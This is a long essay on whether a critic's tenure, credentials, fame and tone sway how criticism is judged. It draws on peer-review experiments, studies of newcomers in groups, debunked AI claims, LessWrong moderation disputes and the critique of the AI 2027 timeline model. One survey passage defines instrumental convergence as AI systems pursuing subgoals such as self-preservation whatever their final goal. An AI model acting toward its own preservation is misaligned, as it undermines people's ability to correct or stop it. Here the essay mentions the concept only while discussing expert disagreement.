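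In *Rules of engagement*, psychologists found something similar in arguments about the refugee crisis. People preferred Dutch critics of the Dutch and Middle Eastern critics of refugees, which simple favouritism towards their own side would not explain. If technical disputes work the same way, an outsider who criticises an AI company may lose some credibility even with readers who have no connection to the company. But nationality divides people much more deeply than forum membership, so the effect may differ in size.

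People may accept an insider's criticism more readily but find it more painful. *Beneficial effects of communicating intentions when delivering moral criticism* describes earlier experiments by Rösler and colleagues in which participants reacted more emotionally and defensively to negative feedback when it came from their own group, probably because people care more about what their own group thinks of them. A company that seems hurt by a former employee's criticism but indifferent to a professor's may be taking the employee more seriously.

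### What happens when the newcomer has the right answer?

In all these experiments the criticism was a matter of opinion, so nobody could say whether a group lost anything by resisting it. Sydney Phlegar, Kareena del Rosario, Oana Dumitru and Tessa West avoided this problem in an experiment published in *Communications Psychology* in June 2026, by giving 370 three-person teams a hiring problem with a correct answer. The news site Silicon Canals describes the experiment in detail.

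In one experiment, two members of each three-person team spent five minutes in a text chatroom discussing what makes a good airline pilot, while the third, the newcomer, watched a nature video. The team then had ten minutes to choose one of four applicants for a pilot's job. The notes they all received made Candidate C look like the weakest, but one member also had extra notes that made C clearly the best. Teams chose C 28.7% of the time when one of the original pair had the extra notes, and 15% of the time when the newcomer had them.

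Teams failed to use most of the information, no matter who had it. In pilot tests, 75% of people who saw all the notes picked C, the correct choice, while a team choosing at random would have been right a quarter of the time. The newcomer's teams did worse than chance because the shared notes supported other choices and the one person with better information rarely changed the outcome.

Everyone also received a fake test score, in either the 40th or the 80th percentile for insight into people. Teams chose C 23.5% of the time when a high scorer held the notes and 16.0% when a low scorer did. The uncertainty range for that gap includes zero, so the result doesn't show whether high status helps.

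The experiment does not isolate the effect of being new. The original pair had spent their five minutes talking about the job, so the newcomer was less prepared as well as less familiar. Each team had only one newcomer, who was therefore also the odd one out. It is also unclear from the percentages whether teams ignored the newcomer or the newcomer pressed the point too gently. Newcomers with the key notes reported more conflict over the task than newcomers without them, but no more than original members who had them. The researchers had not registered their predictions in advance, so the result needs repeating.

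Groups seldom use what newcomers know, according to a review of fifty years of research that Kane and Rink wrote with two colleagues and cite in *When and how groups utilize dissenting newcomer knowledge* (2016). The exceptions include groups that have been performing badly and cases where the merit of the newcomer's idea is easy to demonstrate. Kane and Rink draw on an idea from the 1950s that members build up credit with a group and use it up when they dissent, and a newcomer starts with almost none.

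They had also found that newcomers who proposed a change using "we" were accepted more, and had their ideas used more, than those who used "I" and "you". In their 2016 experiments, this worked only for newcomers who were joining permanently. Earlier research suggested that groups could use a temporary member's knowledge without accepting the person. This may help outside auditors, since the group doesn't have to decide whether to accept them as members. A stranger who joins a forum and begins with a criticism is in a worse position, because the members may be judging both the person and the argument.

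Criticism from a newcomer does not always count for less. In *Newcomers and the Innovative Group Process*, Hayashi (2023) used chatbots to study group problem-solving in two experiments with 231 psychology students. A newcomer with a different perspective shifted the majority more than a dissenter who had been in the group from the start.

In a 2009 experiment by Phillips, Liljenquist and Neale, groups performed better when their newcomer came from outside their own social circle, but they felt less confident and thought they had worked together less well. The newcomer's ideas were not the reason for the improvement. *The Pain is Worth the Gain* also reports that when the newcomer came from the established members' own social group, members who sided with the newcomer felt validated but did worse than those who did not. How pleasant a discussion feels therefore seems to be a poor guide to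 how well it is going.

### Is tenure ever a fair signal?

The best argument for using tenure is that newcomers often know less. A nurse three weeks into a job may propose something the hospital tried and abandoned ten years ago. Long-standing members also have a record others can look up and a reputation to lose. Newcomers can open another account, as Stenberg found at curl. A forum that screens first posts is responding to the same problem.

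But long tenure also selects for agreement, because people who think a group's basic assumptions are mistaken are less likely to stay for eighteen years. Veterans have learned from one another too, so the agreement of ten may add little to the opinion of one, as with the disciples of Goldman's guru. A newcomer's dissent is more independent, and newcomers may notice things that members have stopped seeing, though none of these experiments tested whether they do.

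None of these studies measured whether newcomers are right less often. Hornsey's critics were fictional, and the researchers did not check whether the hospital had the faults described. The criticism was equally true or false whether it came from a newcomer or a veteran, but that alone doesn't make the staff irrational. If veterans' criticisms are more accurate in real life, a reader who cannot check a complaint has a reason to give a veteran's more weight. If both groups are right equally often, tenure is no evidence of accuracy (a likelihood ratio of 1), and the entire penalty is a mistake.

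The pilot-hiring experiment can't settle this either. The person with the extra notes was always right, so teams could only lose by resisting the newcomer. In a real workplace, some newcomers' suggestions are bad, and a group that resists them all also avoids the bad ones.

Until someone compares how often newcomers and veterans are right, the weight given to a critic's tenure should depend on the claim. Tenure should count for much more when the claim concerns a group's history or the reasons behind a rule than when it concerns something the critic saw directly. Someone who leaves an AI company after a short stay, as Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months, can still report accurately what colleagues said in a meeting, but is less well placed to say how the company's attitudes have changed over the years. If a critic posts a script that reproduces an error in a published test score,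 anyone able to run it can check the error without considering the critic's tenure.

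## Do credentials and famous names change the verdict?

Length of membership matters only inside one group, but a degree, a famous employer or a prize still counts when a critic addresses another group, and a reader can look it up in a minute. The best evidence of how much these things sway people comes from peer review, in which scientists judge one another's papers before publication, because an experimenter can show reviewers the same paper under different names. The scientists being reviewed are not critics, but their reviewers, like readers of a criticism, assess a technical argument and may be swayed by the name attached to it.

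Visible names seem to disadvantage newcomers here too. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compares 71 leading computer science conferences and reports that newcomers' papers are underrepresented at conferences where reviewers can see authors' names.

### How much does a Nobel laureate's name help a paper?

Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, had about 54,000 citations when he wrote a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career colleague at Chapman University who had 42 citations. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used the paper in an experiment in which a journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review it. Some saw only Smith's name, some saw only Inoua's and some saw neither. Nobody had posted the paper online, so reviewers could not look up who had written it.

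The cleanest comparison covers 313 reviewers who accepted invitations that named no author. The manuscript each of them then opened listed one author or none.

| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 22.5% | 18.6% | 38.2% | 20.6% |
| None | 48.2% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 1.8% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 65.3% | 24.8% | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The odds of avoiding a "reject" were about six and a half times as high under Smith's name as under Inoua's. Although the text was the same, reviewers who saw Smith's name also thought the information was newer and the conclusions were better supported by the data.

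Smith's name also attracted reviewers. Of the researchers who replied, 38.5% accepted an invitation that named him and 28.5% accepted one that named Inoua. Reviewers who accepted knowing that Inoua was the author were gentler with him. After Huber's team adjusted for this, Smith still had an advantage, but Inoua did not do significantly worse than an anonymous author.

The experiment used a single paper and an extreme contrast in fame. It also cannot show which reviewers were right, because nobody knows how good the paper was. A laureate's name is fair evidence for someone deciding whether to open a paper, but these reviewers had the whole manuscript, and the name still changed their verdicts greatly.

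*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes an older and more notorious experiment, in which Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve published papers to the same journals under invented names and institutions. Editors and reviewers recognised three. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often for serious flaws in method. Some of those eight might also have failed a second review under their original names, since reviewers disagree a great deal. When one AI conference sent a set of papers through two parallel committees, the results implied that repeating the selection would keep only 38% to 64% of the accepted papers.

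Tomkins and his colleagues ran an experiment on a whole conference, WSDM, which covers web search and data mining and had always shown reviewers the authors' names. For 2017 they randomly divided the reviewers into a group that saw names and affiliations and a group that did not, and assigned each of 500 papers to two reviewers from each group. They used the scores from the reviewers who saw no names as a measure of quality, then tested whether the other group favored prestigious authors more than that measure would predict.

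When reviewers could see names, the odds of a favourable review were 1.63 times as high for papers with a famous author, 1.58 times as high for those with an author from a top-50 university, and 2.10 times as high for those with one from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. A paper that otherwise had a 25% chance of a favourable review would have had about a 35% chance with a famous author and 41% with an author from one of those companies. Reviewers who saw names also volunteered for fewer papers, 19.9 on average against 24.9, and favoured those from top universities and companies.

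These figures may be too high. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, note that two reviewers who could not see the names agreed only weakly, so their scores were a rough measure of quality. If top universities do submit better papers, some of the quality that those scores missed will look like favouritism. They showed that, under plausible conditions, the test can report a nonexistent bias at least half the time, when it should do so 5% of the time. They did not claim that WSDM's reviewers were unbiased. The objection does not apply to Huber's experiment, because everybody reviewed the same paper.

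A famous institution may also count for less than a famous person. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts, varying the author's country and university, and found only weak evidence that either affected the ratings (*Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, 2021).

### What changed when an AI conference hid the names?

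ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, publishes reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. It showed reviewers the authors' names until 2017 and hid them starting in 2018. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy, 2021) analysed 5,027 submissions from around the change. Scores fell for the third of papers with the most-cited authors and barely moved for the rest. Acceptances did not change significantly, probably because many of those papers were good enough to get in without the higher scores.

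Reviewers also disagreed with one another more after 2018, which suggests that they had been using names as a common shortcut. Papers that ICLR rejected in 2018 received fewer citations over two years than those it rejected in 2017. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers who could not see names were better at spotting weak work, but they accept that such reviewers may instead have been harsher on novel papers, which tend to gather citations slowly.

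Hiding names works only partly, because authors may post a paper online before the reviewers read it. Software faults can also reveal names. In the 2026 review cycle, a fault in the conference's review platform exposed the people behind more than 10,000 submissions, about 45% of the total, according to *ECHO* (2026). *Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared papers from that cycle that had been posted early with papers that had not, and sorted the authors' institutions into ten tiers of prestige. Its estimates imply that the average rating rose from the bottom tier to the top by about 0.45 points on a ten-point scale when the authors were hidden, and by about 0.64 when a reader could have identified them.

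Most of the link between prestige and ratings was there even without a visible name, presumably because authors at better-known places submit somewhat better papers on average. Visibility added about 0.19 points, which may be an overestimate because authors who post early tend to come from more prestigious institutions.

The same researchers had five AI models rate 600 of the papers, changing only a line describing the author. All the models except OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated papers 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when the line described a well-known researcher with over 100,000 citations than when it described a less established one.

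Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, studied the 10,416 ICLR papers from 2019 to 2025 with borderline scores, where a senior reviewer called an area chair had to decide. Among papers with equal scores, area chairs accepted those with no author from a top-25 computer science institution slightly less often. The gap was 3.4 percentage points where an early posting had revealed the authors and 0.2 where it had not. A strict test could not rule out chance for the overall gap in those years, but the 2.8-point gap in the 2026 papers passed it.

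They then compared citations for papers with the same scores. If area chairs had held less prestigious authors to a higher standard, those authors' papers should have been cited more than others, among both accepted and rejected papers. Instead, they were cited less in both groups. Area chairs may therefore have been using the institution as a rough but fairly accurate guide to quality. However, citations are a biased measure of quality, because work from famous institutions attracts attention whatever its merits.

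### Who found the faults in three AI claims?

In each of the next three cases, well-placed people made or praised a striking claim about AI, and someone with less standing found the fault. All three were chosen because the critics were right. This selection on outcome leaves out critics who were wrong, such as students who mistakenly attacked a professor's paper, and nobody has counted them. The cases can show how a correct critic got a hearing, but not how often critics with less standing are correct.

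On 15 June 2023 Iddo Drori of Boston University posted *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Florin et al., 2023), a paper by fifteen authors, several of them MIT professors. They had collected 4,550 questions from MIT's mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science courses. They reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, answered a test set perfectly when given the right prompts.

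Three MIT seniors, Raunak Chowdhuri, Neil Deshmukh and David Koplow, came across the paper the next morning. They recall doubting the method within an hour and the data within two. They went through the published questions and code, and Wccftech's *No, ChatGPT-4 Can't Get an MIT Degree* (2023) lists what they found. Ten of the questions had no possible solution, so a perfect score on them was a sign that something was wrong. Some prompts contained worked examples that gave away the answer. The program also used the recorded correct answer to decide when to switch to another kind of prompt, so GPT-4 could get another chance after a mistake.

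The students then reran part of the test without worked examples. In the first 96 questions they graded, GPT-4 got about 58% right and 32% wrong. They did not use the paper's full method, so the result does not show what an honest version would have scored. Volunteers with PhD-level knowledge did some of the grading, and the students put the spreadsheet online so that anyone could correct it.

On 24 June, nine days after the paper appeared, three MIT professors among its co-authors announced that Drori had posted it without the consent of many co-authors and despite warnings about its problems. "And no, GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree," they added. Drori withdrew the paper the same day, citing a lack of permission to release the data. He disputed their account, telling the *Chronicle of Higher Education* that they had all helped to prepare and edit the paper (quoted in the 2024 blog post *Here's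 some academic advice for you*).

The students got attention quickly because anyone could open the same files and see the same faults. Their university probably also helped. The *Chronicle*'s headline, reproduced in iSchools' *AI Claim Debunked* (2023), identified the critics as three MIT students. The same criticism from students at a little-known college would have been just as valid, but it might have spread more slowly.

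Correction took much longer when the data were private. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a paper on an unnamed American company that had supposedly given AI tools to its 1,018 materials researchers in a randomised trial. It reported that the tools led to 44% more new materials and 39% more patents. Daron Acemoglu, who had just won the Nobel prize in economics, called the work "fantastic", and the economist David Autor said he was "floored", according to The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* In the EA Forum post *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted*, a user writes that they had seen the paper cited on the forum several times and had taken its findings at face value.

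According to the news report *MIT disavows doctoral student paper on AI's productivity benefits*, a computer scientist with experience in materials science took concerns about the paper to Acemoglu and Autor in January 2025. The two economists took the concerns to MIT, which held a confidential review in early February. On 16 May, six months after the paper appeared, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research. Acemoglu and Autor signed a similar statement.

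MIT did not publish its review, so outsiders cannot see which objections decided it. The BS Detector's author, who has a background in materials science, listed objections that a specialist could have raised from the text alone. Few companies employ a thousand people to discover materials, and very few spread them fairly evenly across fields as different as biomaterials and metal alloys. The paper also used atomic positions to measure the novelty of every material on one scale, although new alloys and new polymers differ from older ones in different ways.

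The author wrote all this after MIT's announcement and admitted to having the benefit of hindsight. But Robert Palgrave, who had criticised earlier work on AI and new materials, had doubted the paper's idea of novelty when it first came out. His doubts did not stop the paper from spreading. The unnamed computer scientist had more effect by persuading two people whose praise had helped make the paper famous and whose complaint MIT was bound to take seriously.

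The third claim came from OpenAI. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model scored at about the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the figure came close to 90 only in comparison with people who took the exam in February, many of whom were retaking it after failing in July.

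| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile overall | GPT-4's percentile on essays |
|---|---|---|
| People who took the exam in July | below 69th | about 48th |
| People taking it for the first time | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

Martínez obtained the same multiple-choice score as OpenAI but questioned how OpenAI had graded the essays. His estimates for first-time candidates and for those who passed rely on statistical assumptions, so they are less certain than they appear in the table.

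Eric Martínez was a doctoral student in cognitive science at MIT and had a law degree from Harvard. A law graduate is more likely than a machine learning engineer to know who sits the bar exam in February. His article came out in a law and AI journal on 30 March 2024, a year after the claim, and by 1 June Machine Learning Times had covered it in *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* (2024). Official exam statistics and journal publication supported his case, and the headline credited his university. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so his percentiles and the students' 58% are now only of historical interest.

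### Do AI researchers know the arguments about AI risk?

People with genuine AI credentials can still be unfamiliar with the subject in dispute. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with training or experience in AI how well they knew certain terms. Of these, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the tendency of AI systems to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goal. And 58% had at most heard of "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems that become more capable than people. The paper's abstract reports that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but its results show that 21% knew the term well or fairly well.

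Many respondents also had gaps in their knowledge of machine learning. In the same survey, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in machine learning theory. Safety researchers were somewhat less familiar than others with some machine learning terms. Much of what Field found therefore reflects ordinary specialisation, which affects both camps.

The sample was small and far from random. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and about 10% replied. People already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship in which Field took part.

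Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the literature. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so their worry may have come first. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of 0.23 with rejecting the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Field also gave everyone a short passage to read, and their views changed only slightly, whichever passage they got. A few pages may be too little to test his explanation, but the result does not support it.

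A sceptical professor who has never heard the term "instrumental convergence" may still know the idea by another name and have a good argument against it. Not knowing the term matters more when the professor claims to have refuted the safety literature.

### What do credentials track?

The ICLR ratings suggest that an author's institution is a weak sign of quality in general. The critics who found the faults in the three AI claims relied on much more specific knowledge. The students could read the code and had studied in the department whose exams it used. Martínez knew the law, and the computer scientist knew something about materials.

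Acemoglu's prize recognizes exceptional work in economics, but it isn't evidence about whether one number can describe the novelty of both a polymer and an alloy. Ballantyne's warning about epistemic trespassing, or judging questions outside one's expertise, applies to people who endorse a claim as much as to those who attack it.

A credential also doesn't show whether its holder has checked anything. Three MIT professors say they never approved the release of a paper that listed them as authors, so a reader who counted their names as three separate checks would have been misled.

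Formal qualifications also miss some people who know the subject. A list of degrees would not have shown Collins's interactional expertise in gravitational waves. Anyone who uses credentials to sort criticisms, as people did in the dispute over Google's paper on chip design, therefore needs to match them to the alleged fault. An undergraduate who has opened the files is a better source on whether test answers leaked into the prompts than a laureate who has read only the abstract. Acemoglu's training, unlike the undergraduate's, is directly relevant to a claim about how a new technology will affect wages.

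## How much does tone matter on technical forums?

Many people on technical forums use pseudonyms. Readers who can't look up a critic's degree or employer have little to judge by except how the critic writes. Two well-known experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether harshness helps a critic's credibility.

In *Brilliant but Cruel* (1983), the psychologist Teresa Amabile had people read favourable or unfavourable versions of book reviews from *The New York Times*. Readers thought the unfavourable reviewers were more intelligent and expert, but less likeable. *Hot topics in science communication* (König and Jucks, 2019) compared neutral and aggressive language in a scientific debate. The aggressive speaker complained of "a series of really dumb methodological mistakes", while the neutral speaker left out "really dumb". Readers trusted the aggressive speaker less and found the information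 less credible.

The two results are compatible, because Amabile changed the reviewer's verdict while König and Jucks kept the objection and changed its wording. Finding fault can make a critic look clever, and adding an insult can reduce trust in the critic. The experiments also measured different things, and readers may think a reviewer is brilliant but still doubt the reviewer's fairness. Neither experiment shows whether harsh critics are right more often.

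### How do forums decide which criticism gets read?

LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and the EA Forum share much of their software and rank criticism in similar ways. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the total, called karma, helps determine how prominently each one appears. Members also build up karma, and those with more of it cast stronger votes, so established members have extra influence over whether anyone sees an outsider's criticism. In the hospital and gaming experiments, newcomers lost credibility in readers' minds, but here the ranking system gives less weight to their allies' votes.

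Readers also vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, so they can reward a careful objection while marking it as wrong. This is sensible because a criticism can be worth reading even when it is probably mistaken.

Moderators screen the first contributions from new accounts, and the LessWrong software restricts how often people with little or negative karma can comment. These limits keep out a lot of spam, but they also give unpopular critics fewer chances to answer replies.

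In March 2025 LessWrong's moderators published a policy requiring people who write with AI help to spend at least one minute on every fifty words and to leave out anything they had not verified or did not understand. A 2,000-word post therefore needs at least forty minutes of work. Because of language models, a long and courteous post no longer shows that anybody made an effort, and the moderators were trying to restore that signal.

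### Why did LessWrong ban a long-standing critic?

In August 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, banned Said Achmiz for three years. Achmiz had commented there for many years and helped build GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the forum. He often left short, blunt comments asking authors for examples or telling them an idea made no sense.

Habryka's main argument was that Achmiz's comments were a burden on other people. He said he had spent around a hundred hours almost every year trying to change how Achmiz commented. A curt question takes a minute to write, but the post's author may feel obliged to answer at length because readers could take silence for defeat. Some people told Habryka that posting on LessWrong felt unrewarding, and when he asked why, they often mentioned Achmiz's comments. Habryka also acknowledged that few people had done more than Achmiz to give the site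 its reputation for not tolerating nonsense.

Achmiz's defenders thought his questions were often the right ones. In their view, an author who cannot give a single example of a claim has a problem, however the question is phrased, and anyone is free to ignore a comment. They also worried that if a forum removes a critic because authors find him exhausting, it will get less criticism of every kind, including correct criticism.

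Neither side counted how often Achmiz was right, and the case for the ban did not depend on it. Forums rely on volunteers to write posts, so a critic who is usually right could still do more harm than good by driving enough authors away. But the authors who leave may be the ones with the weakest arguments, and nobody knows how many of those who left had weak arguments. The ban was a judgement about Achmiz's effect on the forum, so it gives readers no reason to dismiss any particular objection he made.

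### What was wrong with the AI 2027 growth curve?

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a story about AI becoming superintelligent in 2027, along with several research supplements. In June a computational physicist writing under the pseudonym titotal published a very long criticism of one supplement, the timeline model. Titotal had planned to ignore the forecast but changed their mind because it kept spreading.

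The model estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that could do any coding task as well as the company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. One version extended a trend in time horizons measured by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take skilled humans. The forecasters required 80% reliability and started from a horizon of 15 minutes.

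If the horizon doubles every 4.5 months, growth is exponential. The forecasters gave a 45% weight to a faster curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. The time needed for *n* doublings is

45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never passes 45 months. On this curve AI systems can complete tasks of unlimited length within four years.

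titotal pointed out that this happens from any starting point. Suppose the horizon had been 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. Reaching 15 minutes would take about 36 doublings, or 44 months, and the curve would cover everything from there to infinity in one more month. The date of the singularity therefore depended on the 4.5 months and the 10%, and not at all on how capable AI already was. The forecasters had allowed for no uncertainty about the 10%, and titotal thought they had given little reason for choosing it. titotal also fitted a different accelerating curve to METR's eleven data points. It matched them about as well and gave a horizon of a few months in 2030, where the first curve gave infinity.

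Other faults were easier to demonstrate. The model included a speed-up from AI helping with AI research, but when titotal ran the formula back to 2022, it implied that researchers then were working more slowly than they would have without AI. A widely shared graph that its promoters described as the forecast's prediction had not come from the model.

The forecasters paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They apologised for the graph and dropped one of their arguments for accelerating growth. In December 2025 they published a fuller reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, which traced the 2022 problem to a bug. The code had AI speeding up research by a factor of 3.06 halfway to a superhuman coder, instead of the intended 1.87.

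Fixing that bug moved the median date by about nine months. The forecasters also paid $500 to another critic, Peter Johnson. After all the corrections, including a few of their own, this version of the model's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, using forecaster Eli Lifland's estimates. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

They still rejected the main criticism and wrote that they should have given accelerating growth more than 45%. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, and ordinary exponential growth never reaches infinity. They also argued that planning and noticing mistakes help with nearly all long projects, so going from one year to two should be easier than going from one minute to two. To the point about nanoseconds, they replied that a less capable AI should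 also start with a longer doubling time, which would shift the whole curve later.

That answers the thought experiment well, but it doesn't justify the 10%. The forecasters admitted that their choice of curve rested partly on intuition and was highly uncertain. They defended publishing anyway by arguing that people have to make decisions about the future, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

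Many friendly reviewers commented on drafts of *AI 2027*, but one of the forecasters wrote that almost none of them seemed to have looked at the timelines supplement. The critic titotal, who was annoyed by the forecast, read the supplement and raised objections that, according to the forecaster, none of the reviewers had raised.

### Was the title an attack on status?

titotal called the post *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thanked titotal for the substance and agreed with several of the criticisms, but he objected to the word "bad". Readers would have known there were strong disagreements without it. Since many people read only the title, he thought the word lowered the forecast's standing with people who would never see the reasons.

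Mowshowitz quoted a defence by Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher. Nanda thought titotal was mainly trying to tell the wider community that a prestigious model did not deserve its prestige, and he thought a gentler title would not have done this as well.

The argument continued on LessWrong, where one member pointed out that *AI 2027* had used gripping fiction and a publicity campaign to raise the status of its views, and called it inconsistent to complain only about the critic. Habryka, who had helped produce *AI 2027* and said he was biased, thought nothing in it was as crude as calling an opponent's work "bad" in a title. Another member would have preferred a title saying that the graphs were made up and unjustified. That is arguably ruder, but readers can check the claim by opening the code. Someone else conceded that a norm against titles like titotal's could discourage outside critics,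 who may not know the norm exists.

Forum members read and upvoted the post despite its harsh title. When Mowshowitz wrote, it had 273 karma on LessWrong and 213 on the EA Forum, both more than any post of his had received. The forecasters still fixed their mistakes. But the title took up some of everyone's attention, and the December reply has a section on whether the model was "bad".

titotal had also done several things that are much better evidence of good faith than a polite title. They sent the draft to Lifland to check for factual errors, published the code behind their graphs, and warned readers that blog posts, including this one, often contain mistakes. Mowshowitz praised all of this. He also listed titotal's other posts, many of them sceptical about AI, and remarked that he was not saying titotal had an axe to grind, "but it is what it is". That hint tells readers about titotal's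 likely motives, but a bug in the code is a bug whoever finds it.

### Which side did 2026 support?

Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the scenario with what had happened. They estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. METR's time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that matched the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty graph. The many people who judged the forecast by the graph would have expected much faster progress than the model implied. This supports titotal's complaint about the graph, but the model's growth rate was nearly right in the first year.

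The forecasters then began to move their dates earlier. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding.

By August the group had also changed its methods. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses". One was that people disagreed strongly about how much the trend should accelerate, and their answers led to vastly different predictions. This was very close to titotal's central objection. The forecasters now gave the most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

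The largest change came in November, after METR had spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR estimated that scores on a set of tests had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the tests' difficulty gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. METR guessed that about 80% of the extra speed now came from AI itself, and it left some supporting evidence out of the public version.

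In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would be otherwise, which put actual progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November at under 4%. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

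These measurements make the forecasters' original date look much more plausible than it did in June 2025. They also count against titotal's advice not to base life decisions on the forecast, at least for anyone who took it to mean they could ignore 2027. But titotal had called the date poorly supported, not impossible, and the new forecast relies mainly on evidence that did not exist when they wrote. The serious bug in the original forecast does not rule out its date being roughly right.

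### Is "crank" ever a fair verdict?

Anyone could check titotal's main points in an afternoon. Outsiders with sweeping theoretical claims are in a much weaker position. Forrest Landry argues that people can be completely certain that it is impossible to build artificial general intelligence that stays safe in the long term, much as physicists know that perpetual motion machines are impossible. One of his supporters complained on the EA Forum that Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, had lightly read an overview of this work and judged it "crankery".

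The supporter blamed a long list of biases for experts ignoring Landry. For example, safety researchers might resist his conclusion because it threatens their role, and people tend to take an extreme opinion as a sign of fanaticism. Another forum member replied that such explanations are easy to invent. Bias explains why experts ignore Landry if he is right, but it also explains his confidence and his supporters' sense of persecution if he is wrong. His supporters would make the same complaint in either case, so it is not evidence for either. The member advised presenting the argument itself, and the supporter agreed to do so gradually.

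Christiano's decision to stop reading was probably reasonable. Very few outsiders' proofs that a whole field is attempting the impossible can be correct, and checking one properly may take days. But a light reading only justifies saying that the work does not seem worth more time, not calling it crankery. Other busy experts may use that verdict as a reason not to look, and if ten of them do, the work has still had only one light reading, as in Goldman's example of a guru whose followers simply repeat his views.

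Landry suggested testing his kind of certainty by turning the argument into a computer program that runs correctly. That would be much more useful than a dispute about Christiano's motives, but it would show only that the conclusion follows from the definitions. Most of the disagreement would then be about whether the definitions fit real AI systems.

### Why is so much criticism hostile?

titotal had offered an explanation of hostile criticism in an earlier essay on the EA Forum, where they admitted that many attacks on effective altruism are angry or lazy. They imagined a man who hears from polite, well-prepared Christian missionaries and decides to wait for the atheists to knock on his door. None come, because people who think there is no God seldom feel a duty to spend their weekends saying so. He looks online instead, finds a forum full of crude jokes, and concludes that the Christians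 have the better case.

titotal argued that AI risk creates the same imbalance. Someone who believes that AI may kill everybody has a strong reason to write careful articles and found organisations. Someone who finds the idea unconvincing usually goes back to their own work. The sceptics who do spend months on a rebuttal tend to have some other reason, such as moral outrage, dislike of the people involved, or the fun of showing that others are wrong. titotal admitted to the last two.

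If this is right, readers should not infer from the average quality of each side's writing that the politer side is correct. The more motivated side is sometimes right, as titotal thought it was about the damage to the ozone layer, although titotal thinks the missionaries are wrong. The imbalance in tone would appear whichever side was right, so it is almost no evidence for either.

The explanation is weaker as a defence of any single critic. A lazy article can misquote its target, and readers who notice have good reason to trust the rest less. They would be reacting to carelessness, which does bear on accuracy. Anger and carelessness may often go together, but nobody seems to have measured how often angry forum posts are right compared with calm ones.

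Tone also shows whether a critic knows a group's norms. Regular LessWrong readers expect numerical estimates and admissions of doubt, and they reasonably see a claim of 100% certainty as a warning sign, since someone who is never uncertain is probably overconfident. But a critic can learn to write "I'd put this at 70%" without knowing any more about the subject, and a language model can produce such phrases instantly.

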